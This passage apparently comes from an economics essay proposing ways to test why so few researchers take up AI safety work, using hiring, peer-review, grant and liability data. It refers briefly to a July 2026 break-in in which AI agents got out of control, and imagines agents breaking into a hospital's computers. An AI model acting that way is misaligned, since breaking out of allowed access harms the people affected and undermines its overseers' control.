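Akcigit and colleagues assembled data that are nearly sufficient for a hiring test. They matched 63 percent of paper-author pairs to employment records, which follow people even after they stop publishing. A researcher with access could label everyone's papers by topic, then compare the pay of people of the same age and with similar publication records who joined the same developer in the same year. If those who came from safety research were paid less, that would support the idea that salaries draw people away from it, while equal pay would suggest that the number of posts matters more.

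The main confounder is that a researcher's old papers don't show what work they do in a new job. A student who wrote about robustness may join the team that trains the main model. Later papers often don't show this either, because people who move to industry publish less. Akcigit and colleagues found that the move lowered the chance of publishing anything by 30 percentage points.

The sample of safety researchers would also be small. Safety made up 0.5 percent of leading conference papers in 2020. If the same share of the 42,000 researchers mainly studied safety, there would be about 210 of them, spread over many employers. The Census Bureau doesn't allow researchers to publish statistics about very small groups. The earnings data also end in 2021, before most of the growth in safety research.

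A survey of job offers would avoid some of these problems. Fellowship programmes could ask former fellows about every offer they received, including the salary, shares, computing power and freedom to publish. Researchers could then compare offers made to the same person, as Stern did. But people who receive both a safety offer and a capability offer are unusual, because most capability researchers never apply for a safety job.

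A survey could ask a random sample of machine learning researchers to choose from pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in pay, topic and freedom to publish. If most people would switch to safety for an extra $20,000, beliefs can't be much of an obstacle. If they would switch only when the safety job allowed them to publish, the credit account looks stronger. People may not do what they say in a survey, so it would help to compare their answers with the jobs they later take.

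### How long safety posts stay open

Developers advertise many of their jobs online, so anyone could save the adverts each day, record how long each one stays up, and compare safety posts with capability posts of similar seniority at the same company. Quick hiring for safety posts would fit the pay account, while long vacancies would suggest a shortage of willing or suitable people.

Counting job adverts that contain the word "safety" would be misleading, because some are for communications jobs. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI advertised for people to explain its safety work to the public. OpenAI later took down one of the adverts, which could mean that it had hired someone or dropped the idea.

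An outsider also can't tell why a job stays open. It might stay open for six months because the company found only one good applicant, or because four people turned it down. The numbers of offers and acceptances would distinguish these cases, but only the employer has them. If people accept nine out of ten safety offers, the company is short of suitable applicants or is being choosy. If they accept four out of ten, the company should find out whether they object to the pay, the topic or the company itself.

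### Whether reviewers mark safety papers down

According to *PaperScorer* (2026), the ICLR conference publishes its reviews and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers, while NeurIPS and ICML publish only accepted papers. ICLR is therefore the best place to test whether safety papers have a harder time in review. It received 19,814 submissions for 2026, and *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) linked their authors to profiles that show where they work.

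A language model could label the submissions by topic, as Silva did with accepted papers. A researcher could then estimate

log(p / (1 − p)) = f(score) + δ × safety

Here p is the chance of acceptance, f is a curve fitted separately for each year, and "safety" is 1 for a safety paper and 0 for any other. A negative δ means ICLR accepts safety papers less often than other papers with the same score. If δ is −0.3, ICLR would accept 24 percent of safety papers at a score where it accepts 30 percent of the others.

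*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between topics in 50,289 ICLR papers. It found that topic helped predict acceptance even after controlling for scores. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, the median gap between two topics was 6 percentage points. A gap of that size for safety would be ordinary, so it would be weak evidence of prejudice against safety research.

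Comparing safety's acceptance rate with that of another growing topic, such as research on language model agents, would be fairer than comparing it with the overall average. In 2026, ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly, although the two groups had similar scores. Safety is growing fast, so it might do better than average even if reviewers were slightly biased against it.

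Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality either, which is the main confounder. The area chair, who decides after the reviews come in, may notice something the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) faced this problem in *Bias at the Borderline*, their study of whether ICLR favours prestigious institutions. Among borderline papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had acceptance rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than the others.

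If area chairs held papers from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should have done better afterwards than other accepted papers with the same scores, and the ones they rejected should have done better than other rejected papers. Ibrahim and colleagues traced about 70 percent of the rejected papers to later publications and found no such pattern. Papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations whether they were accepted or rejected, though prestige itself may attract citations.

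The same check could work for safety papers, but the field's rapid growth may raise their citation counts, which would make it look as if ICLR had held them to a higher standard.

With one year of data, a researcher could detect only a large gap. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 5,486 borderline submissions to ICLR 2026. If 8 percent were about safety, that would be about 440 papers, and the estimated gap could easily be off by 5 percentage points either way. Detecting a gap as small as 1.6 points would take eight or nine times as many papers.

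The comparison would also miss any bias in the scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) describes an archive of scores from before and after authors replied to their reviewers in 2024 and 2025, which would at least show whether safety papers' scores rise or fall during the discussion. Withdrawals could also distort the comparison, because authors withdrew 5,063 reviewed papers from ICLR 2026 before the decision, and safety authors may withdraw more or less readily than others.

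The definition of safety research could itself produce the result. Under ETO's rules, a paper that relies heavily on better benchmark scores is less likely to count as safety research. If reviewers favor such papers, a comparison using these rules could show an apparent bias against safety research that is really a preference for benchmark results. Repeating the test with a definition based only on the problem a paper studies would help distinguish the two.

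### Whether acceptance keeps people in safety

The credit account also predicts that researchers will stay with a subject that brings them recognition. Luck in peer review offers a way to test this. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of ICLR 2026 decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer had changed their rating by one level. One student's first safety paper may therefore be accepted while that of a student with similar ability is rejected.

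A researcher could take students whose first safety paper ICLR narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, and compare how many safety papers the two groups publish over the next three years. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) has already used data linking ICLR submissions, including more than 10,000 rejections, to publication records. If the accepted students write many more safety papers, credit probably affects their choice of topic. The same comparison for first capability papers would show whether acceptance has a special effect in safety or just keeps people in research.

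The main confounder is that area chairs don't pick borderline papers at random, so the accepted ones may be somewhat better. Many rejected papers appear at another conference a few months later, and their authors get most of the credit anyway, which makes the effect of acceptance look smaller than it is.

### Topics before and after joining a developer

If employers determine what researchers study, researchers should change topics when they join a developer. A test would need each researcher's papers, labelled by topic, for several years before and after the move. The natural comparison group is researchers with a similar mix of topics who moved from one university to another, since some people change direction whenever they change jobs.

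The main confounder is that companies control what their researchers publish. A capability researcher who joins a developer may spend four years on its main model and publish only one safety paper, written with a colleague, so her publication record would suggest that she had moved into safety. Researchers could ask former authors how they divide their time, and even a rough answer such as "mostly capability work" would be more useful than counting their papers.

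A researcher's change of topic may also have come before the change of job. Someone tired of computer vision may join a developer in order to work on language models. Papers she started before applying could help reveal this.

### Applicants near a funding cutoff

Donors can learn what their grants achieve by comparing the applicants they narrowly reject with those they narrowly fund. This requires each applicant's score, the cutoff and a record of what every applicant did afterwards.

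For an example with invented numbers, suppose a donor funds everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. The 100 applicants who scored 70 to 74 receive $150,000 each, while the 100 who scored 65 to 69 receive nothing. Two years later, 60 people in the funded group and 45 in the other group work on safety. If the groups were otherwise alike, the grants added 15 safety researchers at a cost of

$15 million / 15 = $1 million each

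A donor who simply counted the 60 funded people still in the field would think each one had cost only $250,000.

The main confounder is ability, since people with higher scores may be more likely to find safety jobs even without a grant. The two groups' scores differ by about 5 points on average. If each point raises the chance of working on safety by 1 percentage point, ability accounts for 5 of the 15 extra researchers, and the grants added only 10, at $1.5 million per researcher. Researchers usually correct for this by estimating the effect of the score on each side of the cutoff and measuring the jump at the cutoff.

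With groups this small, chance alone could move the 15-point difference by about 14 points in either direction, so the grants might have added hardly anyone or nearly 30 people. Several funders would have to combine their records to get a useful answer. This would also let them see which rejected applicants had received money from another funder.

Some suitable comparison groups already exist, including applicants on the MATS waiting list and projects that Manifund's reviewers endorsed but that received no grant. A funder could get a cleaner comparison by choosing at random among applicants it considers equally good.

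All these applicants already wanted to do safety work, so comparing them can't show whether money would attract anyone else. To test that, a funder could pick 400 capability researchers, send a random half of them a generous personal offer to fund safety work, and see how many in each half were working on safety a year later. If almost nobody accepted, lack of funding would be a poor explanation for why such researchers stay in capability work.

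### Liability, lawsuits and insurance

According to the externality account, developers should do more safety work when they have to pay for more of the harm they cause. Testing this would require monthly counts of each developer's safety staff, grouped by the kind of harm they work on.

A law that covered one kind of harm but not another would allow a good comparison. For example, a state might make developers liable for break-ins by their AI agents but not for their models helping people make biological weapons. The teams that keep agents contained should then grow faster than the biosecurity teams at the same companies. A profitable year would help both teams, so it couldn't explain the difference.

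The main confounder is that new laws and lawsuits often follow an incident. If agents break into a hospital's computers, the developer will probably hire more containment staff even if nobody sues, because its managers are shocked and its customers are nervous. A better test would be a court ruling years later that unexpectedly upholds or removes liability, since it changes what the company might pay without adding new information about the danger.

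Any result would be uncertain because there are so few developers. If a law covers three of six companies, there is a 1 in 20 chance that those three will have the largest increases in safety hiring even if the law has no effect. Developers may also respond by hiring lawyers or buying more computing power for safety tests, so counting only researchers could miss the response.

If hiring didn't measurably change after a small new liability, the externality account could still be right, because the effect might be too small to detect. In the earlier example of a disaster that kills all Americans, the developer's share of the benefits was 68 times its share of the loss. Doubling its share of the loss would reduce that ratio to 34, and the developer would still do far too much capability work.

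Insurance can reduce harm or increase it. An insured company has less reason to be careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's own efforts, such as pricing each client's risk or inspecting its practices, more than offset moral hazard.

Comparing insured developers with uninsured ones would therefore test very little. A better test would be to look at what happens when an insurer changes its terms. If it begins to offer a $50 million discount to developers whose agents pass a containment test, its clients should put more people on containment. Developers that buy the same cover at a flat price have no such incentive. But careful companies may seek out policies with discounts, so the best evidence would come from an insurer that changed the terms for all its clients at once.

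Even a perfect test of this kind couldn't measure the loss to society, because developers respond to what they expect to lose themselves. In the earlier example, the developer would lose $1 trillion whether the disaster killed every American or everyone on Earth. It would hire the same people in both cases, although the loss to society is about 24 times as large in the second. Hiring, publication and funding data don't show how much a researcher's move changes the probability of a disaster or how bad that disaster would be, and measuring the loss to society requires estimates of both.

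### The White House accord as a test

A test is due within weeks, as the six companies that signed the White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised to set up internal safety monitoring teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists further deadlines of 31 January for minimum internal standards and a board meeting to review compliance. All the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

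If a lack of posts limits safety work, the companies should be able to fill new posts quickly without raising pay. If suitable people are scarce, six companies recruiting at the same time should push up salaries or miss the deadline. The accord is a poor test of the externality account because it doesn't make the companies pay for any harm.

The companies could also meet the deadline without hiring anyone. Four of the developers involved already had 373 safety staff in total, by Glass.ai's count, and could put some of those people in a team with a new name. The following invented example shows how misleading an announcement of a 50-person team could be.

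| Where the 50 people came from | People | Added to safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safety research teams | 30 | 0 |
| Product security | 12 | 0 to 12, depending on whether their tasks changed |
| Capability teams | 3 | 3 |
| Outside the company | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 8 to 20 |

Safety research could even shrink. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, the internal team checks that a company's controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems. If the 30 safety researchers in the example spend all their time on these checks, the company has 30 fewer people looking for better methods.

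Someone should record the names and tasks of existing staff before the deadline and follow the same people afterwards, so that relabelling doesn't spoil the test. A firm such as Glass.ai could do part of this from public profiles. But Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* notes that some of the staff it looked for had vague titles such as "member of technical staff", which could stay the same even if their work changed completely. So the companies would have to say how many people on the new team came from each existing department.

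The starting date also matters, because some companies may have begun hiring when they signed the accord in September, or after the break-in in July. A count that started in December would miss those people, while one that started in June would include people the companies would have hired without the accord. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, so their safety hiring could be a rough comparison, though they differ from the signatories in many other ways.

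### Beliefs and pay after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in in July 2026 offers an imperfect test of the belief account, because pay may have been changing at the same time. The break-in gave researchers a vivid example of AI agents getting out of control, so if beliefs matter, more people should have applied for safety jobs afterwards. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. A share sale can make staff much richer and a job at the company more attractive.

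In the pay example, a researcher chose capability work if the extra salary after tax, (1 − t) × G, was more than V, the take-home pay she would give up to work on safety. Suppose that before the break-in G was $240,000, the tax rate was 40 percent and V was $150,000. The capability job paid an extra $144,000 after tax, so she chose safety. The break-in then raised V to $180,000, but higher share prices raised G to $320,000, or $192,000 after tax. She would now choose capability work even though she was more worried than before, so someone who looked only at her choice of job would wrongly conclude that the break-in had reassured her.

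Surveys could separate the two changes by asking the same people, every few months, how large they think the risk is, how much pay they would give up to work on safety, and what jobs they have been offered. No large survey seems to have done this just before and after July 2026. Asking people now what they believed in June would be less reliable, because they may misremember.

Comparing employers could help separate the effect of Anthropic's share sale from the effect of the news. Staff at Google DeepMind heard the same news as staff at Anthropic, but their parent company's shares had been on the market for years. If equally many people at both companies applied for safety jobs elsewhere, the share sale probably made little difference. But Anthropic's staff may have stayed until they could sell their shares, so a rise in departures several months after its November listing could reflect worries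 that began in July.

Controlling for pay could also hide part of the effect of beliefs. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear a scandal will convince staff that they are working for "the bad guys" and make it harder to hire and keep people. A developer may then have to raise salaries. If worried researchers stay only because of the raise, a comparison at constant pay would not show the effect of their worry, but a comparison of what each company had to pay before and after the scandal would. If pay offers for capability researchers rose at the company responsible but not at its rivals, that would support the belief account.

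### Which data exist and which disclosures would be enough

The publication tests could start now, while the hiring tests mostly depend on the developers.

| Data | Who has them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews and decisions | Anyone | No equivalent for rejected papers at NeurIPS or ICML |
| Published papers and their topics | Anyone | Little of the developers' private research |
| Employers and earnings | The US Census Bureau, which gives approved researchers access | No record of whether a job is in safety |
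| Job adverts | Anyone who saves them | No applicants, offers or acceptances |
| Scores of rejected grant applicants | Funders | No shared record of what applicants did next |
| Teams, full pay, job offers and computing power | Developers | Few published figures |

Even the public data arrive late. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the publication figures only to 2024, so they can't show how researchers responded to events in 2026.

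A developer wouldn't have to publish individual salaries or describe secret projects. Every three months, it could report the following for capability work, safety work that mainly protects customers, and safety work that mainly protects outsiders:

- full-time equivalents and the share of computing power;
- new staff, including how many came from each of the company's other teams;
- staff who left, and whether they went to safety or capability jobs;
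- job offers, acceptances and median pay, including shares.

Reporting safety staff as full-time equivalents would answer Anthropic's objection that safety is part of many teams' work. If 100 engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safety, the company would report 20. It would also have to publish its rules for dividing the work and keep them the same between reports. The auditors that the companies have promised to hire could check the figures by interviewing a random sample of staff.

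Some figures might reveal a company's plans or an individual's pay. Developers could publish them after a six-month delay, combine the figures for very small teams, or give the detailed data to the Census Bureau and let approved researchers use it there.

The most useful data developers could release would be the number of job offers and acceptances for safety and capability posts, along with the pay offered. A company that makes 20 safety offers and gets 19 acceptances could probably hire more safety researchers at the same pay. If it makes 200 offers and gets 40 acceptances, creating more posts won't help much until it finds out why the other 160 people declined.
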